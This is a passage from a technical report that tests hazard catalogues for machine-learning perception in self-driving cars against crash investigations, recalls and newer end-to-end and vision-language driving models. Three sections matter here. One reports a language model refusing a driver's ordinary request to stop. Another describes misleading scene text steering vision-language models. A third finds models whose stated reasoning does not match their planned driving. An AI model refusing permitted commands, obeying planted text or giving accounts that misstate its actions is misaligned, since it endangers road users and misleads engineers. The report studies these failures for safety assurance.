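The figures also do not describe ordinary traffic, because the researchers balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. They ran 100,000 simulations where their formula called for trillions, and describe the results as approximations. A more basic limitation is that the network assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, so it would not recognise a new one in the recordings, even though it can calculate how much data would probably contain a new category of a given frequency.

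Other work measures coverage without estimating what is missing. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) collected over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from the same set of motorway recordings. They measured how well the scenarios cover the operational design domain and the recordings themselves, but left measuring completeness to future research.

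More data may not solve the problem if there are very many rare scenarios. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, if triggering events have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown dangerous scenarios may be unaffordable. For example, suppose that one failure in 1,000 is of an unseen type. If there is only one such type, engineers have a 95% chance of finding it within 3,000 failures. If there are 1,000 such types, each causing one failure in a million, 3,000 failures will reveal about three of them, and the chance that the next failure is of an unseen type will barely change.

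## Testing the catalogues against road incidents

Outsiders don't have the hundreds of sorted failures that the statistical methods need, but investigators and manufacturers have described a few road incidents in detail. For each incident, outsiders can ask whether engineers would have learned of the problem beforehand from a catalogue.

### Rules for the test

Someone who has just read about an accident can usually find a catalogue entry to fit it, so it is important to set the rules first. The starting point is the official account of what failed, such as an investigation report or the recall notice that a manufacturer files with NHTSA. The next step is to compare that failure with the catalogue text of the time. The two Bosch lists suit this best, because they deal with perception on the road and readers can compare the wording of 2020 with that of 2024. An incident can involve several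 failures. Each failure in perception gets one of these verdicts, and so does an incident with no reported perception failure:

- **Named:** an entry describes the problem closely enough that an engineer could have written a test for it before the accident.
- **Broad heading:** the failure fits an entry, but so would many unrelated failures.
- **Outside the scope:** the failure arose in a part of the system that the catalogue does not claim to cover.
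- **Missing:** the failure is within the scope, but no entry fits.

Both Bosch lists cover only neural networks for perception. A driving system also has to predict what other road users will do, plan its own movements and sometimes get help from remote staff. A failure in one of these other functions does not count as a gap in either list. The official accounts rarely include whether the perception component that failed was a neural network, so the test assumes that it was.

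The "broad heading" verdict needs the most care. One entry in the 2020 list is "unknown behaviour in rare critical situations", and almost any serious crash looks like a rare critical situation afterwards. Willers and colleagues themselves wrote that people can hardly identify such situations in advance, because a network responds to data and not to what a scene means. The entry is a useful reminder to look for unknown problems, but it should not count as a prediction of any particular one. A quick way to check an entry is to see which failures it would exclude. "Rare critical situations" excludes only common or harmless failures, so it is much less specific than "dependence on labelling quality", which excludes every failure of a network with good labels.

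This verdict can also hide a concern missing from the catalogues if nobody has published the cause of the failure, as in the earlier example of the undetected pedestrian.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed record of what the software did. The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it kept changing how it classified her.

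| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the neighbouring lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
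| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path by combining its earlier positions with the usual goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The software discarded the earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, so it never detected that the pedestrian was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

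The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. By then the collision was unavoidable, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

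Neither list existed in 2018, so the fairest comparison is with the 2020 list, which also shows whether the list reflects lessons from the crash. There may not have been time to use the full NTSB report, because the paper is dated 23 January 2020, less than seven weeks after the NTSB last checked some of the web pages cited in the report.

The changing classification fits only under the broad heading of brittleness in the 2020 list. That entry covers noise, weather, shifted or rotated images and adversarial attacks, but not output that changes from one moment to the next. Willers and colleagues discuss errors over time in the paper's section on remedies. They suggest that missing an object in a single frame may be harmless, because tracking can compensate, and that missing it in several consecutive frames is much worse. A test based on this advice could easily have overlooked the problem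 in Tempe, because the software detected an object throughout. The tracking, which they suggest can compensate for a missed frame, also discarded its history in Tempe.

In their 2024 list, Abrecht and colleagues include the problem under brittleness, as instability over time, and warn that it makes work harder for a component such as a tracker. The Tempe crash may have had no influence on this improvement. They don't mention the crash there, and their source for instability between video frames, a 2016 paper by Zheng and colleagues, is older than both the crash and the first list.

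The NTSB also found that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and its design did not consider jaywalkers. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross. The closest entry in the 2020 list is about development data that poorly represent the real world, but the NTSB describes an omission in the design, so the verdict is "missing". The entry on misalignment of intention, specification and implementation, which Bosch added in 2024, would cover this omission, though it is broad.

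The discarded positions and the suppressed braking are outside the scope of both lists. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Neither change required a better classifier. Unstable classification was much more dangerous in this car than it would have been with a more tolerant tracker, and engineers could not have learned this by examining the classifier alone.

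Uber's earlier experience would not have helped much either. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about six metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

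The pedestrian entered a crosswalk just after the traffic light for the cars had turned green. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

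The car stopped tracking the pedestrian 0.9 seconds after that first impact and classified her correctly only intermittently. Braking as soon as she entered its lane would have avoided a collision, but the car sped up slightly, hit her at 30 km/h, and then braked to a stop with her underneath.

The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to pull over. One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Remote staff in Arizona connected when the car was already moving. The car stopped after the software detected that a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

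The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so this is a case for SOTIF. Losing track of the pedestrian and failing to recognise her legs were perception failures. In the 2020 list they fit only "rare critical situations". The 2024 text comes closer because it describes objects that a network detects only sporadically. However, it attributes this to small changes in the input, whereas a person thrown from one car towards another changes position and posture a great deal. "Broad heading" therefore seems right for both lists, although a more lenient judge might choose "named" for the 2024 list.

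The misjudged impact is the hardest case to classify in the test. According to Koopman, the software relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser scanners. Neither list has an entry for a sensor blind spot shared by every car in the fleet. The comparison with Czarnecki and Salay's seven factors showed the same gap. But the lists cover networks, not sensor placement, so it is probably fairer to call the blind spot outside their scope than missing from them.

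The remaining failures are clearly outside the scope. Not anticipating the first collision was a failure of prediction, and moving off with a person under the car was a failure of planning. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed remote staff's approval before moving again, since it had information suggesting that somebody had just hit a pedestrian nearby.

The recall in Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units and changed only the subsystem that detects a collision and chooses the response. Cruise reported that the updated car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for a test fleet to encounter reliably.

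The recall did not address how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians before a collision. NHTSA had also been investigating this, after two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Waymo's recalls, 2024 and 2025

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them itself, so a recall is often a formal report about software it has already replaced. In the six filings used here, Waymo left the cause field empty or marked it as not reported, so only the description of the defect indicates which function failed.

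**A towed pickup truck.** On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the software may have wrongly predicted how such a vehicle would move. Waymo reported no difficulty detecting the pickup, so this prediction failure is outside the scope.

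Waymo described the arrangement as exceptionally rare, so someone could have classified the case under "rare critical situations" without considering scope and counted it as a success for the list. The second collision also shows that a rare triggering condition can cause repeated failures once it occurs, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

**A utility pole.** On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

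- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The low score was a perception failure, but Waymo did not explain it. Poor labels, too few examples of poles, or an evaluation that paid too little attention to dangerous objects could have caused it, and the lists have an entry for each. The verdict is "broad heading". A commentary, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

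Waymo changed both the software and the map. A correct map would have prevented this crash despite the low score, and a correct score might have prevented it despite the faulty map. A team that checked only the map or only the score could easily have judged the risk to be small.

**Gates and chains.** Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven, and Waymo reported nine more, for a total of 16 between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but didn't say how many had each cause. Both lists have entries on data that don't cover the road well enough, and these fit the detection failures, but brittleness, another "broad heading", would fit a thin chain just as well.

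A longer list would probably not have helped here, because Waymo had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement through its safety process and was working on updates when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. The software version in the recall remedy came out that November and reached the whole fleet in late December.

**Stopped school buses.** In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars that were stopping or had already stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it.

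The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The danger came from combining the feature with the new prediction method, so the case is outside the scope of a perception catalogue. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, and deployed a correction in November 2025. A year later, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that federal regulators were investigating whether the correction had worked, because reports of illegal passing had continued.

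### Incidents in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The case is outside the scope because perception worked and the decision was wrong.

As an interim measure, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, in effect narrowing their operational design domain. This can make the cars safer at once, but the software still has the same weakness if an unexpected flood occurs.

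Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs announcing a closed ramp and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was going on. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

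Failing to recognise the signs and zones was a perception failure. Abrecht and colleagues use an unfamiliar road sign as an example, so this problem might have counted as named in the 2024 list if Waymo had traced it to a lack of similar signs in the training data. Without a published cause, it can only be rated "broad heading". The wrong priority was a planning failure, which is outside the scope.

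Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways on 25 June, but this did not solve the whole problem. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports a further recall in November after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy at that point and was keeping its cars off freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that California's motor vehicle department had barred them from the state's freeways a few days earlier. (It also cites a report of 3,871 affected vehicles, the same number as in the earlier recall.)

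Some of the year's other incidents cannot have a verdict yet, because the available accounts do not identify what failed:

- In January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) records minor injuries but no cause. It would be easy to file this under hidden pedestrians, but the software may have detected the child as early as anything could.
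- The second Waymo recall in November concerned intersections where a person directs the traffic. The cars may have misread the signals or responded to them wrongly.
- Avride, another developer of automated driving systems, recalled 223 vehicles in August because they might change lanes or merge without yielding. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* links the recall to an investigation of 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The car may not have detected the other vehicles, or it may have detected them and moved anyway.
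- Tesla filed a crash report that Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes as formally classified as a remote operator collision. If the operator caused the crash, it would be outside the scope of a perception catalogue.

### The verdicts together

That leaves eight cases. The verdicts use the catalogue of the time, or the 2020 list for Tempe.

| Case | Perception failure | Verdict | Problem elsewhere | Pattern |
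|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Changing classification | Broad heading (named in 2024) | Tracker discarded earlier positions; software suppressed braking | Gap between components |
| Uber, Tempe | Design ignored jaywalkers | Missing (broad heading in 2024) | As above | Missing concern |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Lost the pedestrian and did not recognise her legs | Broad heading | Misjudged impact; car moved before remote staff could intervene | Gap between components |
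| Waymo, towed pickup | None reported | Outside the scope | Wrong prediction of movement | Failure of one function |
| Waymo, utility pole | Low damage score | Broad heading | Map lacked a road edge | Gap between components |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Poor detection in some cases | Broad heading | Wrong response in others | Known problem not yet fixed |
| Waymo, school buses | None reported | Outside the scope | New prediction method set off an older feature | Gap between components |
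| Waymo, flooded road | None; the car detected the water | Outside the scope | Car slowed but did not stop | Failure of one function |
| Waymo, construction zones | Did not recognise signs and zones | Broad heading | Wrong priority among hazards | Known problem not fully fixed |

One of the six perception failures revealed a missing concern, and Bosch has since added an entry that covers it. The other five fit only a broad heading and were not named in the list at the time.

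This result probably makes the catalogues look worse than they are. The test leaves out concerns that engineers read about and treated successfully, because those caused no crash. The lack of published causes also makes it hard to count any failure as "named". But the estimate of one missing concern in six could also be too low, because any of the five broad verdicts could conceal another. Even if all six failures had matched specific entries, the calculation used for a team's 300 failures would show only that unlisted concerns cause less than about 39% of such failures. That calculation also requires a random sample, and six of the eight cases come from a single company.

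All eight accounts describe a problem outside perception, and three describe nothing else. In four cases, the danger came largely from how components worked together. Uber's tracker, for example, discarded its history each time the classification changed. In two other cases, Waymo knew about the problem, but its cars kept hitting barriers or entering closed lanes while it worked on a remedy. A longer list of perception concerns would probably not have prevented most of these incidents, but a review of how each component handles errors or changes in the others might have prevented more of them.

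## Testing the catalogues against newer driving architectures

The incident reports describe perception, prediction and planning as separate functions, and the Bosch catalogues cover only perception. Developers are now merging these functions into larger networks, giving the networks a memory, and building on models that other companies trained for other purposes. Even a list that was complete for the networks of 2024 might not be complete for these newer ones.

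### The limits of the 2024 list

Abrecht and colleagues state which systems their fourteen concerns apply to. The list covers perception networks that meet these conditions:

- The network is non-recurrent, meaning that it keeps no memory of earlier inputs.
- It learns by supervised training. This includes variants in which only some of the data have labels, or the labels come from the data themselves.
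- It makes dense predictions, such as a class for every pixel or a position for every object, instead of giving the whole image one label.
- There is no feedback loop from its outputs to its later inputs.
- The surrounding system stays much the same. Adding a new type of sensor, for example, would be a major change.

They also say that end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path, brings additional kinds of learning and additional challenges. They don't list these challenges.

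Because these conditions are stated limits, not every problem outside them should count as a gap. Each concern below therefore gets one of three verdicts. It is a *lifted restriction* if it arises because a system no longer meets one of the conditions. It is *known in new form* if an existing entry would lead an engineer to the problem, even if the tests or remedies have to change. It is *new* if no existing entry would lead an engineer to it.

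### Networks with memory

Many perception networks now combine the images from all of a car's cameras into one view from above, and add information from earlier moments. *PredMapNet* (2026) describes two ways to add this earlier information. In stacking, the network processes several past frames together each time. In streaming, it processes one frame at a time and passes a summary on to the next step. Streaming takes less computing power and can use information from further back in time.

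Memory often helps, but it can also preserve mistakes. *RESBev* (2026) uses past frames to predict what the view from above should look like, then uses the prediction to repair a corrupted view. *RCT-AD* (2026), however, warns that degraded information in memory can affect later perception, prediction and planning. With stacking, a bad frame stops having an effect once it leaves the stack, but streaming has no such cut-off. *ForeSight* (2025) proposes also using forecasts of objects' movements as input to later detection. If the network wrongly forecasts that a cyclist will turn, the forecast could influence where it detects the cyclist next.

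The 2024 list excludes recurrent networks and feedback loops, a restriction that newer driving architectures lift. Its closest entry to a persistent error is brittleness, which covers predictions that flicker between frames. A persistent error is almost the opposite problem, and a test that rewards stable output could make it look like an improvement.

The evidence is mostly reasoning from the design. A fairly simple direct measurement would be to corrupt one frame and count how many frames pass before the output matches that of an undisturbed run.

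Sensor fusion is also a weaker defence against brittleness when one network processes the images from all the cameras, because a weakness in the shared part may affect every camera at once.

### End-to-end driving

According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), end-to-end learning treats the whole driving task as one optimisation problem. Developers no longer have to write rules for every rare situation, and the network can form whatever internal representation suits the task. It usually learns by imitating recorded human driving.

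Unlike a perception network, an end-to-end network steers the car directly, so its mistakes affect what it sees next. A small mistake can put the car in a position that never occurred in the recordings the network was trained on, where further mistakes are more likely. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes this as a basic weakness of imitation learning. Testers can find such problems only in a closed loop, where the network's decisions determine its next inputs, because an open-loop test just compares the network's plans with a recording.

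*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia. In the first, an open-loop test, the model planned paths through simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, and 58.1% of those paths ran into the obstacle. In the second, the model drove in a simulator built from recordings of real streets and could replan as it approached a stopped vehicle placed 40 metres ahead. About four in five runs ended in a frontal collision, compared with about one in four without the vehicle, even though gentle braking would have been enough.

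This concern comes from lifting a restriction in the 2024 list, which excludes feedback loops. The evidence that the concern matters is good, although it comes from simulation.

**Networks trained by imitation can learn false causes.** A human driver who is braking for an obstacle has usually already been slowing down, so the car's recent speed is a good predictor of the driver's next action. A network trained to imitate drivers can therefore learn to continue whatever the car is already doing. This works well on recordings, where the human has already started braking, but on the road the network has to start braking itself.

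*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites work in which models drove competitively using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions, with no view of the road. *DriveMLP* cites a planner that lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop performance when it received more information about the car's own state.

Cercola and colleagues found the same pattern in Alpamayo 1.5. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. They also ruled out two other explanations for the collisions, that the model lacked information about the obstacle and that it couldn't plan a stop. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal image data, almost without error, whether an obstacle was there. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position while the model was generating its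 path, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The collisions therefore happened because the information about the obstacle had too little influence on the planned path.

Ordinary test data would probably not have revealed this. In 273 situations from real recordings, only 2.5% of the planned paths touched the object ahead, which was usually a car parked at the kerb. Human drivers rarely have to brake at the last moment for something stationary in their lane, so recordings contain few such situations.

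False causes only just count as a known concern in a new form. The entry on misalignment of intention, specification and implementation covers networks that score equally but have different weaknesses. That describes the problem correctly but wouldn't lead many engineers to test the influence of the speed record. A more specific entry would be useful, since remedies exist. For example, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes a network in which one branch plans from the surroundings alone, without data on the car's own motion.

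**Engineers may have no intermediate outputs to inspect.** A separate perception component produces a list of objects that engineers can compare with labels, but an end-to-end network may not. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two end-to-end models in 100 simulated scenarios with work zones, jaywalkers and hidden road users. Both ran red lights, even in clear weather. If the models had a separate perception component, engineers would first check whether it had detected the light.

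This is a new form of incomprehensibility, because engineers now have to treat the whole driving task as a black box instead of just perception. Developers can train the network to also output a list of objects, or try to read the objects from its internal data, as Cercola and colleagues did. But their result shows the limits of this remedy, because Alpamayo would have passed a test of whether it had registered the obstacle and would still have hit it.

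### Pretrained foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that one organisation trains on a huge, general dataset and others adapt to their own purposes. A carmaker that uses one avoids much of the training and gets a model trained on far more data than its own fleet could record. However, the carmaker usually has no say in how the model was made.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examine what this means for safety cases in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026). They point out that the usual assurance methods follow a network from data collection to testing, but a company that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its data or training.

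Several entries on the Bosch list become harder to address as a result. For example, developers who don't know what the training data contained can't rule out leakage, because the data may have included a public test set. They can still record new test images, but they can't check the training labels or look for biases in the training data.

Unknown training data are a new form of a concern that the catalogues already cover. Schnitzer and colleagues' list has an entry for untrustworthy data sources, and Abrecht and colleagues include pretraining among the choices that developers must justify. Developers now have to justify that choice when they can no longer inspect the training data.

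Ashmore and colleagues also described inherited defects in their 2019 survey, but Feakins and colleagues provide an example that would have been hard to imagine then. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a driving command. When the driver said "Stop here please", three of the four models chose the command to stop, but GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request.

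Developers train general-purpose models to decline some requests, and the researchers attribute the refusal to too much of this training. One refusal is not enough to estimate a rate, and they present their experiment only as proof that such failures can happen. But no carmaker would deliberately train a network to refuse to stop, so the behaviour was almost certainly already in the general-purpose model.

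Adapting a model can also create problems. Feakins and colleagues cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others, who found that further training on seemingly harmless data can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

### Models that use language

Vision-language models take in images and text and produce text. Vision-language-action models also produce a planned path, often after writing a short explanation such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". Developers hope that reasoning in words will help the models handle rare situations and make their decisions easier to check.

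**Invented objects** are a known concern in a new form. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) counts three kinds of error as hallucinations: reporting an object that is not there, missing a real one, and reporting the wrong number. Sämann and colleagues had already listed the first two among their five types of error in 2020. In the terms of ISO 21448, an invented object is an output insufficiency, so "hallucination" describes the symptom without identifying its cause.

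It can be a common symptom, though. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three models in a simulator. In scenarios with a pedestrian, the model ORION mentioned nonexistent things at a rate of up to 72%, compared with up to 21% for two versions of Alpamayo. ORION had been trained on data from the same simulator and the Alpamayo models on data from real roads, so the comparison should have favoured ORION. On one empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck, and failed to finish in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

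**Text in the scene taken as an instruction.** A driving system has to obey some text, such as a sign closing a road, and ignore other text, such as an advertisement. A vision-language model receives both as pixels, with nothing to mark which it should obey. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this problem. The models often made little use of signs, and those with better spatial perception tended to follow misleading text more readily than helpful text. When the researchers used separate models for perception and decision-making, over 95% of the helpful signs still had their effect, but only about 3% of the misleading ones did.

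This concern is new. It resembles the adversarial patch on the stop sign, but that patch makes the network misperceive the scene. Here, the model can read every word correctly and still misjudge the words' authority, so training it to perceive better would not necessarily help. The main weakness of the evidence is that the principal tests involved editing images and handling household objects. The paper uses driving for its motivating examples, but the rates in traffic could be quite different.

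**Stated reasoning that does not match behaviour.** In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected a thousand unusual driving scenarios, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They compared the steering and acceleration that each model described with those in its planned path. The table shows how often everything matched, and the average distance between the planned path and an expert driver's.

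| Model | Built for | Scenarios with a full match | Distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 14% | 2.5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 16% | 3.3 m |
| OneVL | Driving | 39% | 3.7 m |
| AutoVLA | Driving | 29% | 22.1 m |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robots | 44% | 3.9 m |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robots | 50% | 8.6 m |
| Molmo2-ER | Robots | 3% | 19.1 m |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General use | 39% | 4.0 m |
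| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General use | 33% | 4.3 m |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General use | 30% | 8.4 m |

A full match is a strict standard, because one wrong action out of four fails it. Even so, the best planner in the table had one of the lowest rates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) similarly reports that the models that predicted paths most accurately were among the most likely to give reasons that did not fit those paths. Developers who select a model by accuracy alone may therefore get less reliable explanations.

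When the actions described in words disagreed with the path, the described actions were usually better. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of the car's motion to convert these actions into a path, which typically improved the plan.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used an easier test. They took the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155, slightly fewer than the half expected by chance.

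Results seem to conflict on whether the text influences the path at all. Nguyen and colleagues inserted false text about a stopped car while Alpamayo 1.5 was driving on an empty simulated road, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than it did without the text. They concluded that the model's reasoning strongly affects its driving. Manalu and colleagues edited the text for real scenes and found that this changed the path at most a fifth as much as blanking out the cameras did. Cercola and colleagues found that the text had even less influence on how far the car planned to travel. The most likely explanation is that text matters more when the images provide little information. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits because the simulated images were unfamiliar to the model.

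Agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its planned driving can be misleading too. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION had the best overall agreement in their tests. But when they replaced its reasoning with one meaningless repeated word, its planned distance fell by 0.85 metres, almost twice as much as with a genuine text about braking. *Commit2Drive* (2026) mentions, among other remedies, a monitor that rejects plans that contradict the text. Such a monitor could catch some dangerous mismatches, but it could not show that the stated reason was the real one.

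This concern is also new, although it is similar to incomprehensibility, which means that engineers lack an explanation. Here they have a plausible explanation that may be wrong, and they might use it as evidence in a safety case or to find the cause of a crash.

Slow inference is a safety concern because the car keeps moving while the model computes. In the Talk2Drive tests, three of the four models took 1.8 to 3.7 seconds on average to turn a spoken request into a command. At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 to 51 metres in that time. The fourth model, which writes out its reasoning first, took 105 seconds in the worst case. These figures include more than a second for transcribing speech. A network designed to run in the car should be much faster.

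Slow inference is a known concern and has hardly changed. In discussing evaluation, Abrecht and colleagues note that a late prediction can do as much harm as a false one, and Sämann and colleagues listed efficiency as a separate entry. The main difference is that longer reasoning can now improve an answer but make it too late to use.

### Frequent fleet updates

Manufacturers can send new software to a whole fleet within days, which lets them correct a dangerous weakness quickly. After an update, however, the existing test results and driving records describe the previous version.

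If a fleet drives 10 million kilometres in the month between updates without a certain kind of failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than about once in 3.3 million kilometres, by the same bound that applied to a team's 300 failures. After twelve such months on unchanged software, the bound would be once in 40 million kilometres. If earlier driving no longer counted as evidence after each update, the bound would stay at once in 3.3 million kilometres however many months the fleet drove.

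Some of the evidence should still hold after a small update, but it's hard to know how much. Two versions of Alpamayo, which Manalu and colleagues describe as having the same architecture but different final training, suggest why. When the researchers reversed the decision in the model's text, the older version's path moved about 3% as much as it did when they blanked out the cameras, and the newer version's path moved about 18% as much. Yet the share of scenes in which the path followed the stated direction barely changed, from 49% to 46%. Nobody could have known that only the first result would change substantially without repeating both tests.

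The 2024 list assumes a system without major changes, so evidence that expires when a network is updated becomes a concern once that restriction is lifted. This classification is borderline, because retraining a network on the same sensors is a smaller change than the major changes Abrecht and colleagues give as examples. Their entry on distributional shift over time covers changes in the world around a fixed network, but not updates to the network itself.

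### What newer documents have added, and how quickly

| Concern | Closest entry in the 2024 list | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors persist in memory | Brittleness | Lifted restriction | Reasoning from the design |
| The car's actions change its inputs | Distributional shift over time | Lifted restriction | Closed-loop simulation |
| Imitation learns false causes | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Known in new form | Experiments on several models |
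| No inspectable intermediate outputs | Incomprehensibility | Known in new form | Reasoning from the design |
| Unknown training data | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | Known in new form | Reasoning about access |
| Inherited defects | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | Known in new form | One refusal to stop |
| Invented objects | Several possible causes | Known in new form | Simulation |
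| Scene text taken as an instruction | Brittleness | New | Experiments mostly outside driving |
| Reasoning does not match behaviour | Incomprehensibility | New | Experiments on many models |
| Slow inference | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Known in new form | One voice-command system |
| Evidence expires after updates | Distributional shift over time | Lifted restriction | Comparison of two model versions |

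Only two of the eleven concerns are new, and both come from the use of language. That is a fairly good result for a list that was never meant for these systems, but it depends on generous matching. Several of the "known" concerns fit only a broad entry, and a stricter judge could reasonably count false causes as new too.

Standards have done most to address updates. When ISO (2022) replaced the 2019 version of ISO 21448, it added a clause on the operation phase, which follows the function's release to users. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, goes further, with sections on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument and on retraining, revalidating and reapproving a system.

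The ISO document covers new architectures in much less depth. ISO states in the introduction that the document is not restricted to specific AI methods, but supervised learning is the only type of learning named in the section headings. The headings do not include end-to-end driving, pretrained models or language models. Feakins and colleagues found a few short passages on value alignment, which means that a system behaves in line with human values and intentions. An engineer could classify the refusal to stop as a value alignment problem, but the passages offer little help in preventing it.

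An annex to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) applies the specification to particular uses. A related technical report, which is still in preparation, does the same, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists it as a project begun in June 2026. Outside the standards, the DriveSafe taxonomy deals with unsafe requests to a driving assistant more than with a network that steers.

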